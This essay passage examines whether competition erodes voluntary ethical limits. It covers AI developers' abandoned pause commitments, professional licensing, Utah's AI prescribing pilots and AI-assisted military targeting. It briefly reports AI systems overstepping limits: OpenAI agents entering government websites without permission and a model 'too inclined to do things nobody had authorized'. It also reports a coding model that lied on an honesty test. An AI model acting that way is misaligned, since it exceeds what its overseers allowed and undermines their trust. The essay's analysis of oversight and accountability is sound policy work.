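Firms under this pressure can promise each other to behave, as the chemical industry did after the Bhopal disaster. Its American trade association started Responsible Care in 1989, a programme with codes of conduct for members but no explicit penalties for ignoring them. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. Dirty firms probably joined to improve their reputation and relied on other members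 to cut pollution.

### How soon do rivals catch up?

All of this evidence comes from industries that change slowly by the standards of AI. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, Mansfield (1985) asked 100 American firms how soon their rivals learned about new products and processes. Rivals usually knew of a decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. They then had to build their own version, and an earlier study by Mansfield and colleagues found that competitors had imitated about 60% of successful patented innovations within four years.

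AI developers have much shorter leads. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These gaps are between finished models, so they already include the time a rival needs to build its own version.

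If a developer with a lead of L months pauses for d months while its rivals keep working, it loses d/L of its lead. In the table, two weeks is half a month and six weeks is a month and a half.

| Length of delay | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| 6 weeks | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 months | 100% | 50% | 25% |

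A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead but only an eighth of a twelve-month one. A carmaker two years ahead of its competitors would lose only a sixteenth of its lead.

But a company that loses half its lead can lose less than half its customers, because contracts, habit and the trouble of switching keep many of them in place, as ChatGPT's slow decline in market share suggests. The company also loses less if its rivals stop at the same time.

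### When penalties arrive too late

Speed also affects the penalties for misconduct. The keep-or-drop condition assumed that gains and losses begin together, but customers, courts and regulators need time to find out what happened and respond. If the losses begin only after D periods, dropping a limit pays if

T × g − (T − D)(r + qF + h) > K

The invented firm in the first section gained 10 per period from dropping its limit, lost 8 per period in penalties, looked five periods ahead and faced a removal cost of 12. If the penalties start immediately, its gains minus penalties total 10, which is less than the removal cost, so it keeps the limit. If they start one period late, the total is 18, and the firm drops the limit. Any delay longer than a quarter of a period is enough for the firm to drop it.

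The length of a delay, measured in periods, depends on the industry. Suppose that one period is one generation of products and that regulators take a year to act in every industry. If a carmaker brings out a new model every five years, D is 0.2 and the left side is 11.6, so the carmaker still keeps the limit. If an AI developer brings out a new model every three months, it sells four generations before regulators act, so D is 4 and the left side is 42.

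A large enough fine could make up for the delay, provided the company expects to be around to pay it. But current fines are small. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, at a time when investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion.

Gallagher also describes a case in which a week's delay was apparently too long. In February 2026 Google upgraded a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on a difficult benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when performance rises materially. Google told the Midas Project, a group that tracks such promises, that the older model's evaluations applied to the upgrade, and later added that it had done more tests. Seven days after the upgrade,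 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that people had been using an unannounced new model all week. If so, the Midas Project was still asking about the upgrade when Google made its next release.

Faster competition also gives a company's internal product reviewers less time, which Frimpong (2026) calls "temporal compression" in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*. As development cycles shorten, an ethics team may still complete its review but have no chance to change the decision. The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, public statements and reports of governance problems. All four faced intense competition, so the comparison can't show how much better their reviews would have worked without it.

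Speed does favour restraint in one way. A developer that expects rivals to copy it within weeks has less reason to drop a limit, because its advantage would last only those few weeks. But once every developer has dropped the limit, none can restore it alone without falling behind.

### A promise to pause

Developers' safety policies show how they respond to this pressure. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the policy listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic set an ethical limit on itself by promising to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

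Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards, including those against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. But the old policy would have required Anthropic, at a later stage, to have protection strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights. The new policy instead recommends that protection for the whole industry.

Anthropic argued mainly that if it slowed down while its rivals didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor reported that a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

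Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, gave a different reason for it. He said the old policy put staff under enormous pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because finding that it had could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He didn't believe this had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements. But it shows a real weakness of strict limits in a fast market. If the company that checks for a danger would also lose the most by finding it, the company has a strong reason not to find it.

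The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly malicious rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic loosen them when any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which could happen at almost any time in a race between similar companies.

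Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, note that Anthropic's old policy started from strict safeguards and let the company relax them if its rivals were lax. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every company waits for the others to move first, they all keep strict safeguards under the old rule but weak ones under the new rule. Anthropic also promises to match competitors' better safeguards where the costs are similar, but this helps only if a competitor adopts them first.

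Their overall judgement is more favourable than this suggests. They disliked the change at first but came to think that an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep, and they welcomed new public reports on risk. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

OpenAI already had a similar clause. Since April 2025, its set of safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the rival. These conditions slow the weakening of safeguards but don't prevent it, because a company can stay slightly stricter than a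 rival whose safeguards keep weakening, and both can still end up with very few.

By July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and many of its reviewers share its concerns, so another panel might have given higher grades. The finding about commitments depends less on the choice of panel, because the changes appear in the companies' own documents.

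Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies when they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training wouldn't tolerate lost returns. But competition doesn't explain every failure. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and said the rule didn't apply to coding models. Since xAI broke the rule so soon, it may not have taken it seriously.

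### Pauses without a promise

Several developers held models back within months of dropping their promises, so unilateral limits do not always fail under pressure.

OpenAI acted first, after two alarming events described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In July, a test of its models turned into a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then saw early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August it suspended work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and on 18 August it announced a wider slowdown. The business outlet Yicai reported (刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*) that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it was about to deploy. Its largest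 planned run remained on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored.

OpenAI was in a poor position to give anything up. Its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and its investors were disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. Shleifer's argument implies that a firm like this would be the first to give in to competitive pressure. But OpenAI still had its investors' money to spend, and the attack on Hugging Face had probably made carrying on look bad for the company too.

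In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, after its agents had entered government websites without permission. A week later it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had become more persistent and too inclined to do things nobody had authorized. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

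On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had separately paused the release of some finished models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. Some headlines mistakenly called the pretraining delay a delayed release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

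This restraint delayed Anthropic by six weeks, which by the earlier calculation could be half of its lead. But OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out, so Anthropic's position relative to its main rival may hardly have changed. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do much damage, though one morning's share price can reflect many other things.

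Another commenter wondered whether the pause was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to move its computing power to later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell, and the same doubt applies to OpenAI, which might have paused a training run that was already going badly. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, access similar to an employee's, so they may eventually be able to say whether its pause was real.

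Developers increasingly use each new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require them to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before doing so with a significantly more powerful model. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own, during which it can use the new model for safety work but not for research that makes future models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would accept if every developer had to do the same. The company calls this a first step and may extend it. For now, the gap is a rough measure of how much competition reduces restraint, even in a developer that says it wants to slow down.

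Earlier voluntary delays were longer. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. Two cases are too few to show a trend, and delaying a release differs from delaying training. But a six-month delay today would use up most developers' entire lead.

Competition appears to have made pauses shorter and left them to each company's discretion, without ending them. The drawback is that outsiders don't know when a company has decided not to pause. The old promise was meant to remedy this, because everyone can see when a company breaks a public promise to pause.

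### Can competition pull standards up?

Amodei thinks competition can also spread restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this the "race to the top". Anthropic asks recruits who chose it because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

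Some evidence supports this. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later built on them. But Anthropic's retreat in February may have been just as easy to copy as its original policy, and recruits can't tell a rival about safeguards that no company has. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that, by Amodei's own account, a company has the most influence when it leads, and leading speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks the leading companies' safety standards are still far too low to justify that acceleration. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they know Anthropic likes to hear it.

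Amodei doesn't think that example is enough, and wants laws that apply to every leading developer. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal for common limits on the same day, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Their proposal would cap AI's abilities at a level that rises as safety methods improve.

### Do common rules serve the leaders?

Many people distrust these proposals because of who is making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it, having had two profitable quarters and with a stock-market listing ahead. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. One user quoted by InfoQ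 compared Anthropic to a runner who nears the finish and then asks the government to close the track.

Simple arithmetic supports part of this objection. A developer that is three months ahead loses half its lead if it stops alone for six weeks, but none of it if the law makes everyone stop. A common rule therefore greatly benefits whoever is in front. But a leader that cared only about safety would want the same rule, because it could then be careful without handing the lead to someone less careful. We can't tell from the proposal alone which kind of leader is making it. Delaying alone, and giving up some of its lead, would be better evidence of a developer's sincerity, to the extent that outsiders can confirm it.

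The details of a rule reveal more than the motives behind it. David Sacks, a former White House official responsible for AI policy, attacked a draft law that he says Anthropic's lobbyists have circulated in Congress. He says it covers any model trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is 1% of the roughly 10²⁷ that the most advanced models now use. Existing laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. The draft also counts fine-tuning towards the total, so a start-up that adapted a large open-weight model might have to pay for audits and embedded evaluators. A company with billions in revenue can absorb these fixed costs much more easily.

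Amodei says Anthropic supports only rules that fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. If Sacks has described the draft correctly, the draft doesn't meet that standard very well. But this is an objection to the threshold, which Congress could raise a hundredfold without changing what the law would require of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The economist Bruce Yandle noticed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans closed their competitors. The bootleggers' profits were a good reason to check who had written the exceptions, though they didn't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

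### What shared rules changed in other industries

Foreign bribery is the closest precedent, because one country restrained its firms before others did. In 1977 the United States banned its firms from bribing foreign officials. *Forbidden Payment* (Hines, 1995) found that American business in countries where bribery was common then fell sharply, and concluded that the law had weakened American firms without much reducing bribery. Some competitors' governments, including Germany's, let firms deduct foreign bribes on their taxes. In 1997 most rich countries agreed to ban such bribes, which removed much of American firms' disadvantage against competitors from those countries.

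The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention didn't remove its members' disadvantage against firms from countries outside the agreement. *Leakage in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) found signs in Vietnam that those firms bribed more once tighter monitoring had restrained their rivals. An American law on AI would face the same difficulty with Chinese developers, and with anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model.

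Shared rules also need penalties. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's reactors. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, explains why it worked better than most self-regulation. Each company knew that another accident anywhere could close the whole industry, and a federal regulator was ready to act against any company that ignored the inspectors. Responsible Care had neither strong inspections nor penalties. AI developers today fall somewhere between these two cases. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own, but no developer can discipline another. Competition law also limits what they can agree to, since a pact between rivals to hold back products looks a lot like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some kinds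 of coordination would need the government's support.

Gallagher's preferred model is accounting. An independent board supervised by a federal regulator, rather than the companies themselves, writes the rules that auditors apply to American companies' accounts. These rules haven't ended false accounting, as the 585 cases that Karpoff and colleagues studied show, but they let investors and courts recognize it. AI developers' safety policies have no such common standard, so when OpenAI and its critics disagreed in February about whether its framework had required extra safeguards for a new coding model, nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

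One proposal for AI would have the government set the goals and license competing private bodies to work out the methods and check compliance. The emissions tests show the risk. Every car was subject to the same rule, but the inspectors competed for drivers' business, and that competition weakened enforcement.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) randomly selected some factories to have auditors assigned to them, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The embedded evaluators at AI developers are still closer to the old arrangement, because companies invite them in voluntarily and so can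 choose them and ask them to leave.

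## Do the lessons of professions and armies apply to AI?

Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, but an accountant who signs false accounts can lose the right to practise. Doctors and lawyers can also lose theirs for misconduct. These professions have kept some ethical limits for generations, even though breaking them can be very profitable.

Several things keep professionals within the limits. They need a licence to practise, which takes years of training to get and which a state board can revoke. Patients and clients can sue them for negligence. Most also expect to work for decades, so they have a lot of future income to lose.

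These things depend on each other. If anyone could practise medicine, a doctor who lost a licence could open a new clinic the next day. Roughly, a professional who breaks a serious rule risks

expected loss = chance of losing the licence × extra yearly earnings × years left to work

where the extra earnings are those above what the person could earn in another job. Suppose a doctor earns $100,000 more than in the next-best job, has 20 years left and would run a 2% risk of losing the licence. The expected loss is $40,000, but it falls to $2,000 in the year before retirement. (The numbers are invented, and the formula ignores discounting, fines and shame.) A hospital that wants this doctor to falsify a record would gain from the fraud, while the doctor would bear the loss. The licence therefore gives the doctor a reason to refuse, which adds to h in the keep-or-drop condition.

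The threat doesn't always work. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Andersen gave up auditing listed companies in 2002 and soon collapsed. For the partner in charge of the Enron account, keeping a huge client probably mattered more than a remote risk to the whole firm.

### Better service or higher prices?

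Economists have mostly suspected that licensing exists to raise licensed workers' incomes. Licensing raises the prices of licensed services by 3–13%, according to Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing*. Hartley and Kleiner's *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (2026) estimates that, across 44 countries, licensed workers earn 6–19% more than comparable unlicensed workers. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, while the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 3.8. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) takes this gap as a sign that regulation partly serves to keep doctors' pay high.

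By the formula above, though, high pay also makes a licence worth keeping. Some of the extra cost to patients may therefore help keep licence holders honest, provided that boards actually revoke the licences of those who misbehave.

The best evidence that licensing improved a profession comes from early American medicine. In *Specialization and Regulation*, Law and Kim (2004) compared states as they tightened their rules at different times between 1880 and 1930. They scored each state's medical licensing from 0 to 7, one point per requirement, such as an exam or a four-year degree. Stricter states had fewer doctors, mainly because of the rules that lengthened training. They found no sign that stricter rules raised doctors' incomes, but their income data covered only 1929 to 1932.

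Stricter states also had fewer deaths among infants and mothers, and fewer from appendicitis. Deaths from cancer, which even the best doctors of the time could do little about, didn't change. If the stricter states had simply been healthier places, cancer deaths might have fallen too. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, that requiring midwives to have a licence reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%.

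Malpractice lawsuits became more common under stricter licensing, even though doctors had probably improved. Law and Kim think this was because licensing defined what patients could expect from a doctor, which made it easier to prove that a doctor had fallen short. If so, licensing and personal liability strengthened each other.

Results for other occupations are much less favourable. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 studies of whether licensing improves quality. Five found that it did, 12 found no effect, 3 found that it made quality worse and 9 had mixed results. The institute campaigns against licensing, and it counts Law and Kim's paper as mixed, presumably because of the lawsuits. Thirteen of the 29 studies are about teachers or estate agents, and others cover florists and tour guides, whose mistakes are rarely fatal. In *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, Hall,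 Hicks and colleagues (2026) compared trips by licensed and unlicensed drivers and found no consistent difference in ratings or driving behaviour.

Both motives seem to have produced these laws. In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (2025), Carollo, Hicks and colleagues traced rules for more than 250 occupations over 150 years. Legislators were more likely to license work in which mistakes seriously harm customers. But in nine major occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work also rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association.

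So licensing probably improves quality where customers can't judge a service and mistakes are dangerous. That would be a good argument for licensing some uses of AI. But nearly all of these studies measure skill. An exam can test whether a doctor recognizes appendicitis, but not whether they would refuse a kickback from a drug company. For ethical limits, the threat of losing the licence matters more than the exam, and that threat only works on someone who has something to lose.

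### What could an AI system lose?

A regulator can withdraw a model from use, but the model has no career to lose. A developer could imitate a doctor's motives by training the model to avoid being withdrawn, but this would be risky because the model would then also have a reason to hide its mistakes, as some doctors do.

The penalty therefore has to fall on people or companies. This is fairly easy when a licensed person still signs the work. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers were responsible for what they filed, so the court didn't need new rules for AI.

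Utah is testing a gradual reduction in that person's role. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients, starting at $4.99 a month. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

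This resembles the way a hospital gives a young doctor more independence. It should catch common mistakes but is less good at catching rare ones. If reviewers find no serious error in n cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, by a standard rule of thumb. The limit is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. A system that made one serious error per 1,000 patients would have a 90% chance of making none in the first 100 and a 61% chance of making none in the first 500.

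Sampling finds rare errors slowly. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If the AI made one serious error per 1,000 renewals, reviewers would typically see the first after about 10,000 renewals, by which time the AI would have made about ten. Patients would probably complain about some of them sooner. The short list protects Nolla's patients more than sampling does, because an unsuitable acne cream usually does limited damage.

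The list doesn't remove the commercial incentive to prescribe. A company that sells prescriptions by subscription may lose a customer whenever its AI decides that no treatment is suitable. A doctor who prescribes an unsuitable treatment risks losing their licence, a penalty the AI doesn't face.

### Who is liable in Utah?

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and running the system, and forbids the company to disclaim liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. Patients physically harmed by the system can still sue under any law that the agreement doesn't waive. The agreement covers both the parent company and its subsidiary, so neither can leave the obligations to the other. It also states that Utah does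 not endorse the product.

This is stronger protection than users of most software get. But if a patient wins more in damages than the company owns, the company can go bankrupt, and its shareholders lose only what they invested. Its managers can start another company, whereas a doctor who loses a licence may never practise again.

The permission is therefore the main thing Nolla stands to lose. It lasts twelve months from the launch and covers only the services in the company's proposal. For a small company with one product, losing it could be as serious as losing a licence is for a doctor. A large developer with hundreds of products would hardly notice the loss, unless the fine or damages were enormous.

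Doctors also have less control over AI's entry into medicine than over entry into their own profession. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, both the office and the agency that regulates the industry must sign off on a pilot. But the state's medical licensing board has no veto. In April, 11 of its 14 members sent a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, and the state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the board considers itself best placed to judge whether a prescription renewal meets the standard of care, while the state found the system safe and declined to suspend it.

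The history of licensing gives reasons to distrust both sides. Doctors might lose work to a service that charges $4 to renew a prescription, and established professions have often supported rules that kept competitors out. But doctors also know a lot about how prescriptions go wrong. Utah's AI office also has a stake, since one of its objectives is to foster innovation.

A model's record doesn't carry over to its replacement, so the results from Nolla's first 500 patients would be little evidence of how well a new model works. Utah requires written approval for changes to the proposal, but a more reliable rule would be to restart the supervised stages after any major change to the model itself.

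Discipline could also be more effective for AI than for people, because suspending a version of a model stops every copy, while suspending one doctor doesn't change how others behave. But suspending a medical model would also cut off all its patients at once, so a regulator may hesitate to do it once millions of people depend on the model. A similar concern was probably part of the reason American prosecutors settled with the accounting firm KPMG for $456 million in 2005 over illegal tax shelters instead of prosecuting it. Andersen's collapse had left four large accounting firms, and another collapse would have left only three.

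### Does restraint help armies win?

Soldiers also often keep ethical limits under extreme pressure, and a few refuse unlawful orders at great personal risk. But most restraint in war depends on what commanders and governments think they will gain from it. If sparing civilians and prisoners helps an army win, competition between armies should favour restraint, and some people expect competition to favour restraint in military AI too.

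Some of the best evidence comes from an early computer system for scoring targets. During the Vietnam War, American forces regularly collected answers to 169 questions about each South Vietnamese hamlet. An algorithm combined the answers into a security score and rounded it to a whole number from 1 to 5. Planners saw only the rounded score. Hamlets that scored 2.49 and 2.51 were almost equally secure, but the first was rounded to 2 and the second to 3, and the lower rounded score led to more bombing.

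Dell and Querubin (2018), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used this accident to compare nearly identical hamlets and found that bombing backfired. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a hamlet had a local communist guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, when the average chance was 38%. It also made guerrilla attacks more likely. Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between a US Army command, which relied on heavy firepower, and a Marine command, which put small units in villages and ran aid programmes. The hamlets on the Marines' side suffered fewer attacks, and people there thought better of the Americans.

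Research on Chechnya suggests the opposite. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian artillery shelled Chechen villages more or less at random, sometimes because the gunners were drunk. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) compared 159 matched pairs of similar villages, one shelled and one not. Rebel attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others.

The two findings can both be right. Lyall counted attacks over a few months, so a village could have become quieter because its people were frightened or had fled, without becoming more loyal to Russia. Dell and Querubin also measured how well local government worked and whether people took part in civic life, both of which matter more to an army that hopes to leave a friendly government behind. Chechnya is also small enough for Russia to flood with troops, while guerrillas in South Vietnam could get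 men and weapons from the North.

Brutality has sometimes helped armies win. In the Boer War, the British burned farms and moved civilians into concentration camps, where about 28,000 Boers died, most of them children. The suffering of their families was one reason the last Boer fighters surrendered in 1902. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes (2008) studied this case and statistically analyzed wars between states from 1816 to 2003. He found that governments attack civilians mainly when a war has become a long stalemate with heavy losses, or when they want to annex land and distrust the people who live there. He also found that democracies were no more restrained than other states.

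Downes's finding makes simple comparisons of winners and losers unreliable. If desperate governments are the ones that attack civilians, many will lose, but they might have lost anyway. The finding also suggests that armies tend to abandon restraint when competition is most intense.

### What made restraint pay

Restraint toward prisoners has helped armies by giving enemy soldiers a reason to surrender rather than keep fighting. In the Second World War, Germany captured 5.7 million Soviet soldiers, and about 3.3 million of them died in captivity. Soviet troops who knew this had little reason to surrender. In 1945 many German soldiers fled west because they expected the Americans and British to treat them better than the Red Army would.

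Civilians can also help an army, mostly with information. Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, compared weekly violence across Iraqi districts from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks increased after American and allied forces killed civilians and decreased after insurgents killed them, probably because people stopped giving information to whichever side had hurt them.

Reciprocity matters most when both sides can retaliate. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, rated how well states complied with the laws of war from the Boxer Rebellion in 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. States tended to comply if their enemies did, and the link was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. They complied well on chemical weapons, which governments control centrally, and poorly on the treatment of civilians, whom any soldier can harm. A government can't easily tell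 whether a massacre was enemy policy or the work of one undisciplined unit, so it may retaliate for a massacre its enemy never ordered, or fail to deter one its enemy did order.

All of these benefits go to the army or the state. A soldier who mistreats captives may worry about being captured himself, but an AI system that proposes targets can't be taken prisoner. It also doesn't need villagers to warn it about a bomb in the road. Any restraint the system shows has to come from its training and instructions.

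The commander's reasons for restraint still apply when AI chooses the targets, because Iraqi villagers who lose a relative to an air strike will blame the Americans either way. Enemy soldiers can also surrender to machines if people are watching through the cameras. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had taken Russian prisoners using only drones and ground robots. If a fully autonomous weapon couldn't recognize a surrender, the side using it would lose the advantage of having enemies surrender to it.

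AI could even make reciprocity work better. A commander can give the same instruction to every copy of a system, so its conduct can be controlled centrally, more like the use of chemical weapons than the behaviour of scattered riflemen. A pattern of strikes on hospitals would be fairly good evidence that the attacks were deliberate policy. But a government could blame a malfunction, and its enemy would find that hard to disprove.

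### A thousand targets in a day

A commander can restrain a targeting system only if they know what it is about to hit. The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 tested this. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, in Newsweek, reported that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. On that first day, two missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

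The causes are still in dispute because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account of what the investigators found. AI is only part of the explanation, despite the headline. The intelligence and satellite pictures were out of date, the office that protects civilians had lost most of its staff, and the military relied too heavily on AI for work that used to take analysts hours.

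Another detail from Bloomberg suggests that much of the failure predated the war. Years earlier, an analyst noticed that the site, once a military building, had changed, and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official database the military uses to choose targets, according to Shafirko (2026), in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*. A careful human planner who used only the official database could have made the same mistake.

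EconoTimes also reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, though he didn't take part in the inquiry. Outlook India reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because software can pass on a database error without malfunctioning, and an officer can approve its recommendation without checking it independently.

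A large number of targets makes such approval more likely. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a proper check takes two hours, checking them all takes 2,000 hours, the work of 250 analysts in eight-hour shifts. Armies prepare many targets long before a war, so they don't have to do all the work on the day. But the information can go out of date, and a last look before firing is the only chance to notice.

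Speed also removes the chance to learn from one mistake before the next one happens. Suppose that one target record in 200 is wrong. An army that strikes 50 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every four days, and can stop to find out why. An army that strikes 1,000 a day will hit about five on the first day, before anybody has investigated the first. Commanders also have a reason to be careful because mistaken strikes lose them local cooperation, but that loss shows up even later.

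AI had already increased the number of possible targets in earlier operations. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The commander on the ground ordered an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said all three were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Without Maven, the commander might never have had to decide whether to attack. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm after it was introduced in Somalia in 2017. Comparing harm before and after its introduction can't show what the software caused, because the US keeps secret which strikes it assisted.

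In response to the Minab strike, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, tightened its targeting procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). By September, the US military still hadn't officially accepted responsibility for the strike.

Using more AI after such a failure may be reasonable. A program could compare thousands of target records with recent satellite pictures, school lists and analysts' notes much faster than people can, and might well have found the note about Minab. But it would have to use different information from the system that proposed the target, because a second program that read only the official database would have wrongly confirmed that the school was a military building.
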